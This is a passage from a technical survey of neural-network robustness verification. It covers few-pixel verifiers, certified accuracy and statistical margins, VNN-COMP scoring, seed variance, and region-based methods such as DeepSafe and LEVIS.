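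For full-size digits they used a larger network, with tens of thousands of hidden neurons, and tested 2,400 images. They stopped at t = 2, where the bounds were close for most images. They also applied the first round to five ImageNet networks on a single photograph, and reported a robustness of 2 for AlexNet and 15 for VGG-16. If 15 is a midpoint, as their definition requires, the interval runs from about 1 to 29 pixels.

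The upper-bound half of the tool worked well as an attack. After one round on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it needed to modify 2.62 pixels on average, fewer than any of the four or five established attacks in the comparison.

### Later few-pixel verifiers

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented a verifier called Calzone at the programming conference SPLASH (2023). *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes Calzone as the first deterministic verifier for L0 balls and introduces a faster successor, CoVerD. Both verifiers are sound and complete, so they provide the proof that L0-TRE lacks. They let brightness vary continuously instead of restricting it to a grid, and they check the original class against the other classes.

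The main idea is to verify many small pixel sets at once. If a network's classification stays the same however 200 chosen pixels change, it also stays the same when any two of them change, so one proof covers 19,900 pairs. The verifier therefore picks a covering design, which is a collection of larger sets such that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. For each set, the verifier runs bound propagation, letting the set's pixels take any brightness. If the proof fails, it splits the set into smaller ones and tries again, and an exact solver checks the small sets that remain.

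The savings grow quickly with t. An MNIST image has about 316 trillion groups of six pixels, and one set of 200 pixels contains 82 billion of them. Larger sets require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail because the network must withstand changes to every pixel in the set at once. CoVerD chooses its sets to balance these effects. It was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five, and within 42 minutes it proved some images safe against any six-pixel change.

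*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) eases that trade-off with bound propagation that uses the fact that only t pixels in a set can change at once. Take the linear function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ at the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where its value is 3.95 and each feature can range from −1 to 1. Changing only y₁, y₂ or y₃ can lower the value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. If all three can change, the lowest possible value is 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12. If only two can change, the attacker will pick the two largest reductions, so the lowest value is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. In the small example network that the paper builds around this function, a property can be proved with the tighter bound but not with the looser one.

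The new bound sped up verification on CoVerD's hardest benchmarks by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The bound usually fails even for one pixel when used alone, without splitting the pixels into sets. The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Calzone supplied the exact count of images that are safe against any one-pixel change.

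| Dataset and network | Correctly classified | Safe against any one-pixel change | Proved safe by the new bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The third column gives certified accuracy at an L0 radius of 1, which the average doesn't show. The small MNIST network classifies 98 images correctly, and changing a single pixel can change its answer for exactly three of them. On CIFAR-10, a single pixel can change the answer for nine images out of 70.

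These verifiers still work on one image at a time. In the 2025 experiments, each attempt could take up to five hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, and some attempts reached that limit. The same machine would take 5.7 years to process the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set if each needed the full five hours.

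## What certificates on a test set say about unseen inputs

The 10,000 digits in a test set already have labels, so a network's score on them is useful mainly for predicting its performance on other digits. Certified accuracy rests on proofs about individual test images, and those proofs stay valid whatever inputs arrive later. When certified accuracy is used to predict performance on untested images, however, it is a statistical estimate that depends on how the test images were chosen.

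### How certified accuracy is computed

A test image counts towards certified accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves it locally robust at the chosen radius. A timeout or an "unknown" result counts as a failure. The score means little without the dataset, distance metric and radius. For example, Leino and colleagues' 63% on digits can't be compared directly with Cohen and colleagues' 49% on photographs, because both the images and the radii differ.

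Since unproved images count as failures, the score is a lower bound on the share of test images that are correct and robust. Attacks give an upper bound, because an image with a known adversarial example can't be robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives both bounds for an MNIST network. A fast verifier certified 14% of the images. A slower one, with tighter bounds in principle, certified only 22%, partly because it often failed to finish its calculation. Running the slow verifier only on images where the fast one had failed raised the certified share to 36%, and attacks gave an upper bound of 48%. A paper that used only the fast verifier would therefore have reported less than half of the share that both verifiers together could certify for the same network.

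Improvements in the score tend to be a few percentage points. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, list the largest gain in each of eleven papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. The gains run from 2.04 to 9.85 points. The only paper from 2025 has a gain of 2.7 points, and the only one from 2026 has a gain of 8. None of the papers gives a confidence interval.

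### What the verification competition counts

The yearly competition VNN-COMP ranks verifiers. Its results are not certified accuracies of networks, though they are easily mistaken for them. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours, which keeps the number of images small. At 100 seconds each, 200 problems take up to 5.6 hours, and the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set would take up to 11.6 days. The table shows the 2025 results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on four image benchmarks. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, and vision transformers are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

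| Benchmark | Problems | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The first and third benchmarks use 100 images for each of two networks. The traffic-sign benchmark uses only three images per network, each at five radii.

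The share of benchmark problems that a tool proves is not a certified accuracy, because the problems are not a random sample of test images. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the vision-transformer benchmark, which uses an L∞ radius of 1/255, and removed every image that a simple verifier could prove robust or a strong attack could break. Suppose that out of 100 random test images, a network misclassifies 40, the simple verifier proves 30 robust and the attack breaks 20. The benchmark would draw on the remaining 10. A tool that proves 62.5% of those, the share α,β-CROWN proved on the actual benchmark, would bring the certified accuracy to about 36%.

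The competition also shows that a reported proof can be wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answer. If tools disagree, a tool that reports a counterexample must supply an input that violates the property, and if none can, the reported proof is accepted. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "robust" gains points on average whenever the chance of a refutation is below 1 in 16. A refutation is unlikely on the vision-transformer benchmark, because its proposers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The 2026 competition used it again, and for at least a dozen of its problems Ladner and colleagues list an answer from only one tool, so no second tool confirmed those proofs, though they may be correct.

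In the 2025 results for CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 problems as robust, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. The two tools therefore contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice. Under the stricter test of counterexamples, NNV placed first on this benchmark with no penalty. Under the second, which allowed for tiny rounding differences, NNV had 19 errors and scored −1,140 points. One of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, but the competition report does not state which method produced these answers.

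### From tested images to new ones

Suppose the verifier is sound and someone drew n test images independently from the same source that will supply the inputs in use. Let p be the probability that the network classifies a new image from that source correctly and the verifier certifies it. The certified accuracy on the test set, p̂, estimates p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives

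probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ t is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

When every tested image passes, a simpler calculation gives a much tighter bound on the failure rate. If a share q of new images would fail, the chance that n independent images all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). That upper limit equals 5% when q = ln 20 / n, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

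| Images tested | Hoeffding margin, either way | Highest plausible failure rate if none failed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3% |
| 200 | 9.6 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |

If a verifier certifies 50 of 100 test images, the share of unseen images it would certify could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Halving this margin of error requires four times as many images, and reducing it to one percentage point requires about 18,400, more than the MNIST test set contains.

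Because Hoeffding's bound holds for every p, it is looser than necessary when p is close to 0 or 1. The small MNIST network from the few-pixel experiments was correct and safe against any one-pixel change on 95 of the first 100 test images. Hoeffding's bound gives a lower limit of 81% for new images, while an exact binomial calculation gives 89%. Both assume that the first 100 images in the file can be treated as a random sample. For an average of radii, such as L0-TRE's, the margin of error also grows with the range of possible values. With 5,300 images and radii of up to 196 pixels, the margin is 3.7 pixels, which is more than the reported average of 2.1.

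These bounds apply to the share of new images that would pass, not to any particular image. Certifying a particular image requires running the verifier on it when it arrives. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) argues that this takes too long in most practical systems and gives that as a reason for global certification. This objection holds for solvers that need minutes per image, but Lipschitz bounds certify a new input almost instantly.

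A certificate computed on an input in use also rules out some attacks that could have produced that input. Suppose an attacker changes the class of a clean image x by turning it into x′, at most ε away. The norm ball of radius ε around x′ then contains x, which has a different class, so no sound verifier can certify x′ at that radius. Cullen and colleagues warn that an adversarial example can have a certificate of its own, but the certified radius must be smaller than the change the attacker made.

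### What invalidates the estimate

The estimate fails if inputs in use come from a different source than the test images. A new camera, another hospital or a change of season may be enough. If the two distributions assign probabilities that differ by at most d for every set of images, then p can change by at most d. With a d of 0.2, a certified accuracy of 60% could drop to 40%, even if the test set was large enough to make the sampling error negligible. Measuring d for photographs is difficult, and more images from the old source don't help. Dependence between the test images also makes the estimate less reliable, because a hundred consecutive frames of one video may carry hardly more information than a single frame.

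Reusing the test set weakens the bound too. When a team tests k finished networks on the same images and reports the best, the margin must hold for all k at once, so it grows to √(ln(40k) / (2n)). For ten networks and 100 images it is 17.3 points instead of 13.6. For a thousand networks and 10,000 images it is 2.3 points instead of 1.4, so the margin on a large test set stays small even after a lot of reuse this way. The formula assumes that the team fixed all k networks before looking at any results. If the team designs each network in response to the previous score, k must include every network it would have built had the scores been different, which can be an enormous number. Using fresh images for the final estimate avoids this problem.

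The estimate also fails if an adversary can choose the starting image. Each certificate covers the worst change inside a ball, but the average over test images assumes that the centre of the ball is drawn at random. If 5% of natural images have no certificate, an attacker who photographs 60 scenes at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one such image, although it may still be robust. Even a perfect result on 10,000 images is compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%, at which an attacker would need about 10,000 attempts for the same chance. A program with a supply of images and a copy of the network can make that many attempts quickly.

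### Differences between training seeds

A certificate applies to one trained network. Retraining with the same data and settings but a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, produces another network whose certified accuracy can be very different. Le and Cao measured this with ten seeds on each of two datasets, MNIST and a set of Mars surface images from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that the network had to classify by whether they showed frost.

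All the networks were small four-layer residual networks. Le and Cao trained them without any measures to improve robustness and stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image, and counted how many images it proved locally robust in L∞. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the standard deviation, calculated from the means, that would arise if all ten networks were equally robust and each had been tested on its own random sample of 100 images.

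| Dataset | Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Expected from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 |
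| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 |

On MNIST the differences between seeds are real and large. The certified shares of the best and worst networks were 83 points apart, although the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. But the radii lie where the certified share falls steeply, by about 30 points for each 0.001 of radius, so its standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to roughly 0.001, or 14% of the radius. The networks tolerate fairly similar amounts of change, but at a fixed radius small differences in tolerance produce large differences in certified share. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier timing out more often on some networks than on others.

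The Mars results are less clear. At five of the six radii, the standard deviation is close to what sampling alone could produce. All ten networks were given the same images, which probably reduces the sampling noise, so some of the remaining variation may be due to the seed.

Le and Cao conclude that seed variance exceeds the gains in the eleven papers they list, and that results in this field are therefore "likely unconvincing". Their data don't support so broad a conclusion, because those papers propose ways to improve certification, whereas Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way and tested them at radii far below the 0.1 that is typical for attacks on MNIST. The experiment doesn't show whether networks trained for certification vary more or less. Their recommendation to report confidence intervals is still sound. With a standard deviation of 28.9 points, even the average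 of ten seeds has a standard error of 9 points, so a comparison based on one network per method could easily favour the worse method.

Le and Cao also object to training several networks with different seeds and keeping the most robust one. To test whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others, they split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' scores on the two halves. The lowest correlation was 0.966 on MNIST and 0.311 on the Mars images, though elsewhere the paper gives 0.963 and 0.455. On MNIST, therefore, choosing the best seed on some images produces a network that is better on others.

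The low Mars correlation is weak evidence that the advantage disappears. If the seeds truly differ by a standard deviation of 4.5 points and sampling 100 images adds 4, the combined standard deviation is the observed 6. Halves of 50 images are noisier, so their correlation would be only about 0.4 even if every true difference carried over. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is also compatible with anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Someone who needs one good network can reasonably keep the best seed, as long as the final estimate comes from fresh images.

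### Guarantees for most inputs from a finite sample

The rule of three can be turned into a certification procedure for a whole input distribution. Draw n inputs independently, run a sound local verifier on each, and accept the network if every one passes. If more than a share η of all inputs would fail, the network passes with probability at most e^(−ηn). To keep that probability below δ, the procedure needs

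n = ln(1/δ) / η

checks. A failure share of 1% at 95% confidence takes 300 checks, and a share of 0.1% at 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900. Such a guarantee is "probably approximately" global. It may be wrong with probability δ, and it permits a share η of exceptions. These exceptions make it compatible with the proof that no useful classifier is robust at every point.

The number of checks is the same regardless of the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network, because each check gives only a yes or a no. All three affect how much computation a check takes, and for large networks that determines whether the procedure is practical.

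Few image classifiers would pass 300 checks in a row at a useful radius, so a variant restricts the guarantee to inputs on which the network is confident. After checking n inputs, let κ be the highest confidence among those that failed. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share η = ln(1/δ)/n of all inputs both fail and have confidence above κ. To see why, consider the most confident of all the inputs that would fail, taking enough of them to make up a share η of the whole distribution. If the failures above κ exceeded η, none of the n checked inputs could have come from this group, which happens with probability at most e^(−ηn) = δ. With 3,000 checks and δ = 0.05, η is 0.1%. This is a share of all inputs, so if only a fifth of them have confidence above κ, up to 0.5% of that fifth may fail.

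"Most inputs" here means most inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. If that distribution draws every pixel independently at random, the guarantee covers visual noise and provides almost no information about photographs. Li and colleagues make this point in defence of their probabilistic program, which learns from examples how to generate new members of a class. They also relax the local check by counting an input as robust if the network misclassifies at most a fraction τ of the points in its ball, and they plot how many inputs qualify at each τ.

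To estimate the share of wrong points without a solver, Li and colleagues sample points in the ball and record the reference class's margin over its strongest rival. They observe that these margins are nearly normally distributed when the radius is small. If the rival trails by four standard deviations on average, it wins at about 0.003% of the points. A random sample of 10,000 points would have a 73% chance of containing none of these, but the normal curve would still give an estimate. A slower method for simulating rare events corrects the estimates on some of the inputs. The estimates are useful for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but an attacker needs only one wrong point, so security requires a tolerance of τ = 0 and a proof. Li and colleagues justify a nonzero tolerance by noting that adding random noise can weaken attacks when wrong points are rare, but this protects only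 networks that use that defence.

### Certificates for several images at once

Some disturbances, such as a scratch on a lens, add roughly the same pattern to every image. Certified accuracy is too pessimistic for these because it lets the attacker choose a separate change for each image. A joint certificate instead gives the number of images in a batch that stay correctly classified under the worst single change applied to all of them.

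Suppose the one-feature classifier has its threshold at 0.55 and each point can change separately by up to 0.2. The points 0, 0.3 and 1.0 are safe, but 0.4 and 0.7 can each cross the threshold, so the certified accuracy is three out of five. However, 0.4 crosses only if it moves up and 0.7 only if it moves down, so if the same change applies to every point, at least four of the five keep their class.

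Assuming that every image in a batch gets the same change helps only when the certificate bounds how many images the change can flip. Certifying that no shared change flips any image requires every image to be robust by itself, because a change that flips one image could be applied to the whole batch. Bounding the number of flipped images takes an exact solver a lot of computation, because it must analyze one copy of the network per image, with all copies linked by the same change.

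A joint certificate extends to new images in much the same way as certified accuracy. The certificate covers every shared change, including the one that does the most damage across the whole distribution, so the certified share cannot exceed the share of test images that survive that change. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to that change, then shows with 95% confidence that at least the certified share minus √(ln 20 / 2n) of new images survive any given shared change, where n is the number of test images. The deduction is 12.2 points for 100 images, and it does not grow with the number of possible changes because the inequality is applied to only one.

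*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier that saves time by verifying several L∞ balls jointly, with each image perturbed independently. A single region around several images would contain too many other inputs, because even the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart, far more than a typical radius. BaVerLy therefore analyses each ball separately through the first layers of the network and merges the results at a later layer, where images of the same class have become more alike.

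If the proof for the merged region succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. Otherwise, BaVerLy singles out a suspicious ball, checks it alone and continues with the rest. It groups images that switch on similar sets of ReLUs, and uses the results from earlier groups to choose the size of the next one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, reducing the total time from 24 hours to 6.

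Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen state that their results carry no guarantee for unseen balls. The time saved still helps with the statistical estimate, because a 2.3-fold speed-up allows 230 checks in the time that 100 separate checks would take. This narrows the Hoeffding margin from 13.6 percentage points to 9.0.

An older technique, shared certificates, reuses proofs for new inputs. It verifies thousands of balls around training images and stores enlarged regions, called templates, of the values that an intermediate layer can take. For a new image, the verifier bounds the values its ball can produce at that layer. If they all lie inside a template, the earlier proof covers the rest of the network and the analysis can stop. Building the templates takes several hours, and the method is incomplete. It saves time only on images that resemble the earlier ones at that layer, and the verifier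 still has to analyse each new ball up to that layer.

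## Regions found by clustering labelled data

A certificate around a test image covers a ball of preset radius, usually small. Labelled data can suggest larger regions. If hundreds of neighbouring inputs have the same label, the inputs between them probably have it too, and a verifier can check whether the network gives that label throughout the region. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) automated this idea and tried it on a collision-avoidance network for drones and on a digit classifier.

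### How DeepSafe chooses a region

DeepSafe relies on k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means places k centres among the data, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run k-means on the labelled inputs. Split any cluster that contains several labels by running k-means again inside it, until every cluster has one label.
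2. Draw a ball around each cluster's centre c. Its radius r is the mean distance from the centre to the cluster's points.
3. Rank the clusters by density, defined as n/r for a cluster of n points, and keep the densest.
4. Ask an exact solver whether the network gives the cluster's label to every input in the ball.

The one-feature classifier illustrates the first two steps. K-means with two centres separates its five training points into 0, 0.3 and 0.4, which belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0, which belong to class 1. The centres are 0.233 and 0.85, and the mean distances are 0.156 and 0.15, so the regions run from 0.078 to 0.389 and from 0.7 to 1.0. Thresholds of 0.55 and 0.6946 each pass both checks. The regions cover 61% of the interval from 0 to 1, but the training points 0 and 0.4 lie outside them. Shrinking the radius to the mean distance leaves out the points furthest from the centre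 unless all the points are equally far from it. Gopinath and colleagues accept this loss because points with another label are most likely to occur in the outer part of a cluster.

The density measure can give a higher score to a cluster with fewer points per unit of volume. In five dimensions, a cluster of 1,000 points with radius 10 scores 100 and a cluster of 50 points with radius 1 scores 50, although the second is 5,000 times as dense by volume.

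A cluster whose points all share one label can also produce a ball that contains a point with a different label. Suppose two points of class A lie at (0, 10) and (0, −10), and one point of class B lies at (6, 0). K-means can converge to centres at (0, 0) and (6, 0), because each A point is 10 from the first and 11.7 from the second. The ball around (0, 0) then has radius 10 and contains the B point. If a solver proved that the network classifies every point in this ball as A, it would also have proved that the network misclassifies the B point. Scanning the data for points with other labels inside each ball detects such cases and takes little computation.

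### Checking one wrong label at a time

Let l be the cluster's label and l′ a wrong one. The solver, Reluplex, looks for an input x that satisfies

‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and f_l′(x) ≥ f_l(x),

where f_l(x) is the network's score for label l. If no such input exists, the region has targeted robustness against l′, which means that the network never classifies an input in the region as l′. If this holds for every wrong label, the network gives label l throughout the region.

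A targeted result can be useful on its own. For a drone, confusing left with right may matter more than confusing a weak left turn with a strong one, so a proof that rules out the first mistake is useful even if the solver cannot rule out the second.

The solver's condition is stricter than the definition requires. If labels A, B and C score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on an input that should be A, the search for B finds a counterexample because B scores higher than A, even though the network predicts C. The network misclassifies this input, but that doesn't show that it ever predicts B in that region.

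Gopinath and colleagues test the wrong labels in descending order of their scores at the region's centre. The highest-scoring wrong label is the most likely to overtake the correct label l somewhere in the region, and Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists. Small regions are also faster to verify because they leave fewer ReLUs undecided.

### What the solver found

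In their 2017 preprint, Gopinath and colleagues tested one of the 45 networks in the collision-avoidance system. The network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft and chooses among five turning advisories. They used k-means to divide 2,662,704 labelled inputs into 7,100 clusters with more than one member and 146 with a single member. They then ran Reluplex for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters.

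| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against all four wrong labels | 18 |
| Proved safe against some labels, timed out on the others | 9 |
| Timed out on every label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These figures add up to 36, and Gopinath and colleagues do not account for the other four clusters.

The network's developers suggested excluding uninteresting counterexamples by requiring the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Reluplex therefore repeated the search on two slices of each of the six regions, one with the heading and speeds fixed at their values in the cluster's centre and the other with them fixed at the cluster's most common combination. In two regions, neither slice contained a counterexample. Restricting the input set with a predicate in this way clears these two regions only weakly, since a cluster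 can contain many other combinations of heading and speed. In the other four, domain experts confirmed that the counterexamples were valid but described them as borderline cases of little importance.

The digit classifier did much worse. K-means produced 4,524 clusters with more than one member from the 60,000 MNIST training images, and Reluplex checked the ten densest. It searched each cluster once for each of the nine wrong labels, and found counterexamples in all ten clusters and in 88 of the 90 searches. The two searches that found none were in the two densest clusters, and each was for the label with the lowest score at the cluster's centre.

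### How much of the domain the proofs cover

The 18 safe regions are 0.25% of the 7,246 clusters for the collision-avoidance network. Checking all 7,100 clusters with more than one member could take 85,200 hours, or 9.7 years, if the searches ran one after another and each used its full 12 hours. The searches are independent, so they could run in parallel on many computers.

Each proof also covers much less than its cluster. DeepSafe built these clusters using L2 distance, but Reluplex can only handle linear constraints, so it checked the L1 ball of the same radius. Gopinath and colleagues justify the substitution with the inequality ‖x − c‖₁ ≤ ‖x − c‖₂, which is reversed. For example, the point (1, 1) is at L1 distance 2 from the origin and L2 distance 1.41. The L1 distance is never smaller than the L2 distance, so any input within L1 distance r of the centre is also within L2 distance r,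 which is the containment they need. They acknowledge that a proof holds only for the part of the cluster that the solver checked.

In five dimensions, that part is small. The L1 ball has volume (2r)⁵/5! and the L2 ball has volume 8π²r⁵/15, so their ratio is

1/(2π²) ≈ 0.051.

About 95% of each L2 ball's volume therefore went unchecked. An L1 ball of radius √5·r would contain the whole L2 ball, so a proof for that L1 ball would cover the L2 ball too. But it would have 2.8 times the L2 ball's volume, so it would be more likely to contain a counterexample or a second true label.

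A rough calculation shows how these losses combine. If a cluster's points filled a five-dimensional ball of radius R evenly, their mean distance from the centre would be 5R/6, and shrinking the ball to that radius would keep 40% of its volume. The solver checks 5% of the smaller ball, or 2% of the original. If all the clusters were the same size, the 18 proofs would cover about 0.005% of the clusters' combined volume.

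The share of new inputs that fall inside a certified region is a better measure of coverage than volume, because inputs in use may concentrate in a few regions. This share can be estimated without a solver by drawing new inputs, measuring their distances to the 18 centres and counting how many are close enough. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. The same distances also certify each new input that falls inside a safe region. If the region has L1 radius r and the input is at L1 distance d from its centre, the input is locally robust at L1 radius r − d, because the ball of that radius around it lies entirely in the region.

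Separate proofs can also be joined, because a property that holds on each of several regions holds on their union (*Certified Mechanistic Edits*, 2026). Two regions proved safe for different labels can't overlap, since the network would have to give the shared inputs both labels. If all regions with different labels are more than ε apart, the network is globally robust on the union at radius ε. In the one-feature example, the gap between the two regions is 0.311, so both thresholds are globally robust on the union of the regions at every smaller radius.

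A single counterexample makes a region unsafe, even if the network is right almost everywhere in it. Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, therefore measured the safe share of each region. They worked with a related system whose correct advisories are known on a grid of inputs, and grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes. If the solver found a counterexample in a box, the program cut the box into four and checked each part. It continued until every side was down to 5% of the full range for that input. Any small box that still failed was counted as entirely unsafe, so the measured share is a lower bound on the true safe share.

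Irfan and colleagues sampled 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, across 45 networks. The networks were safe on a median of 99.66% and a mean of 97.68% of the volume checked. Forty-one exceeded 95%, but the worst reached 67.03%. Most boxes took seconds to check.

These percentages refer only to the boxes. The boxes leave out the gaps between neighbouring grid points with different advisories, where the network has to change its answer, and some gaps between points with the same advisory. The gaps may be extensive. Irfan and colleagues report more than 810,000 grid points and a mean of 75,801 boxes per network. If the first figure is close to the actual count, the average box has only about 11 points. A box needs at least 2⁵ = 32 grid points to extend in all five directions, so more than two thirds of the boxes would be flat in at least one direction and have no five-dimensional volume. Irfan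 and colleagues do not explain how they calculate a share of volume for such boxes.

### When a region contains more than one true label

DeepSafe depends on an assumption that no solver can check:

for all x: if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, then the true label of x is l.

A solver can prove that the network assigns the label l to every input in the region. Those answers are correct only if l is also the true label of every input there. If some inputs in the region have a different true label, the proof is still valid, but it shows that the network misclassifies all of them. If the solver instead finds a counterexample in such a region, the network may be classifying that input correctly.

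The published abstract claims that all inputs in a safe region are "guaranteed to be classified correctly", which is true only if the cluster's label is correct for the whole region. The preprint acknowledges that the cluster and the network can agree on a wrong label when the training data are unrepresentative. For the collision-avoidance network, domain experts confirmed the 18 safe regions, which independently supports the assumption in that case.

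The assumption is harder to defend for digits. The training images in a cluster typically differ from its mean by small amounts spread over many pixels, but the L1 ball also contains images that differ from the mean in only a few pixels, by large amounts. If r were 30 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn 30 black pixels white, enough to add a stroke that makes a 1 into a 7. Gopinath and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to the known weakness of digit classifiers, and they looked at the images to confirm that the errors were real. But even a perfect classifier could fail the check on such a ball, because it would correctly label the 7 as a 7.

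*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the assumption fails for small balls around test images. An expert, called the oracle, assigns each image one or more acceptable labels, and a counterexample is a false positive if its predicted label is one of them. The researchers replaced the expert with other classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of nine classifiers agreed on for MNIST, or at least four of thirteen for CIFAR-10.

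Afzal and colleagues' most detailed test used one MNIST network at an L∞ radius of 0.03. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 695 of 993 images, and the nine classifiers serving as a substitute oracle judged 48 of these, or 6.9%, to be false positives. Afzal and colleagues then examined the images by eye. They rejected 13 of the 48 and found another 44 that the classifiers had missed, for a total of 79 false positives, or 11.4%. (They report 12.86%, but their true-positive rate of 88.63% implies 11.4%.) The classifiers had identified only 35 of the 79, so they are a poor replacement for a person. On a CIFAR-10 network, the false-positive rate rose from 1.95% to 5.7% when they inspected the images in the same way.

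A change of 0.03 per pixel hardly alters what a digit looks like, so the ambiguity must come mainly from the original images. One example is a 0 that already resembles a 6. Regions as large as DeepSafe's add a second source of error, because they allow changes that can turn one digit into another.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a more lenient property that allows the network to give any label the classifiers accept for the original image. On this network, the share of false positives among the counterexamples fell to 3.2%, but the number of images proved safe rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. Most images with a questionable counterexample therefore also had a genuine one, or at least another that the verifier could find. This weakens their conclusion that the standard property prevents verifiers from recognising trustworthy models.

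They did not look for the opposite error, a region that passes even though the true label changes inside it. This is the error that would invalidate DeepSafe's claim of correctness, and solver output does not reveal it because there is no counterexample to inspect.

### Searching for the largest safe balls

DeepSafe fixes a region first and then tries to prove it safe. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the region's size from the network. Given a centre, a solver finds the nearest input that violates a stated condition, and the distance to that input becomes the radius. *LEVIS* then moves the centre in one of two ways.

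LEVIS-α searches for one large ball. It finds pairs of violating inputs on opposite sides of the centre, in several directions, and moves the centre to their average. It repeats this until the radius settles. Suppose a one-input network meets the condition between 2 and 10 and the search starts at 9. The nearest violation is at 10, so the first radius is 1. The violation on the other side is at 2, so the centre moves to 6 and the radius grows to 4.

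Chehade and colleagues prove that in a bounded region, the balls converge to one that touches the boundary at two nearly opposite points. This ball may not be the largest that fits. In an hourglass-shaped region, for example, the search can stop at a ball in the middle of the neck, because it touches both walls and the violations in opposite directions are equally far away, even though both bulbs have room for a larger ball.

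LEVIS-β collects many balls by starting near the surface of a finished ball, moving towards the next violation in a chosen direction until it is outside all the finished balls, and centring a new ball there. Chehade and colleagues present this as a way to cover the whole safe region, because each new ball adds volume. But the added volumes can become ever smaller, and the paper does not report the share covered. On MNIST, most of the balls had a radius below 0.07. An L∞ ball of that radius is a cube with sides of 0.14, and it would take about 10⁶⁶⁹ such cubes to fill the space of 784-pixel images.

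The method looks more practical for a network with three inputs that predicts power flows in a small electricity grid. For this network, the solver found L∞, L2 and L1 radii of 16.24, 28.12 and 47.28, compared with 4.52, 12.88 and 4.80 from Lipschitz bounds. At the solver's radii, the L∞ region has the smallest volume, about 34,000, compared with 93,000 for L2 and 141,000 for L1. Chehade and colleagues chose L∞ for the search partly because they say it gives the largest volume. Their other reason, that cubes fit together with fewer gaps, still holds.

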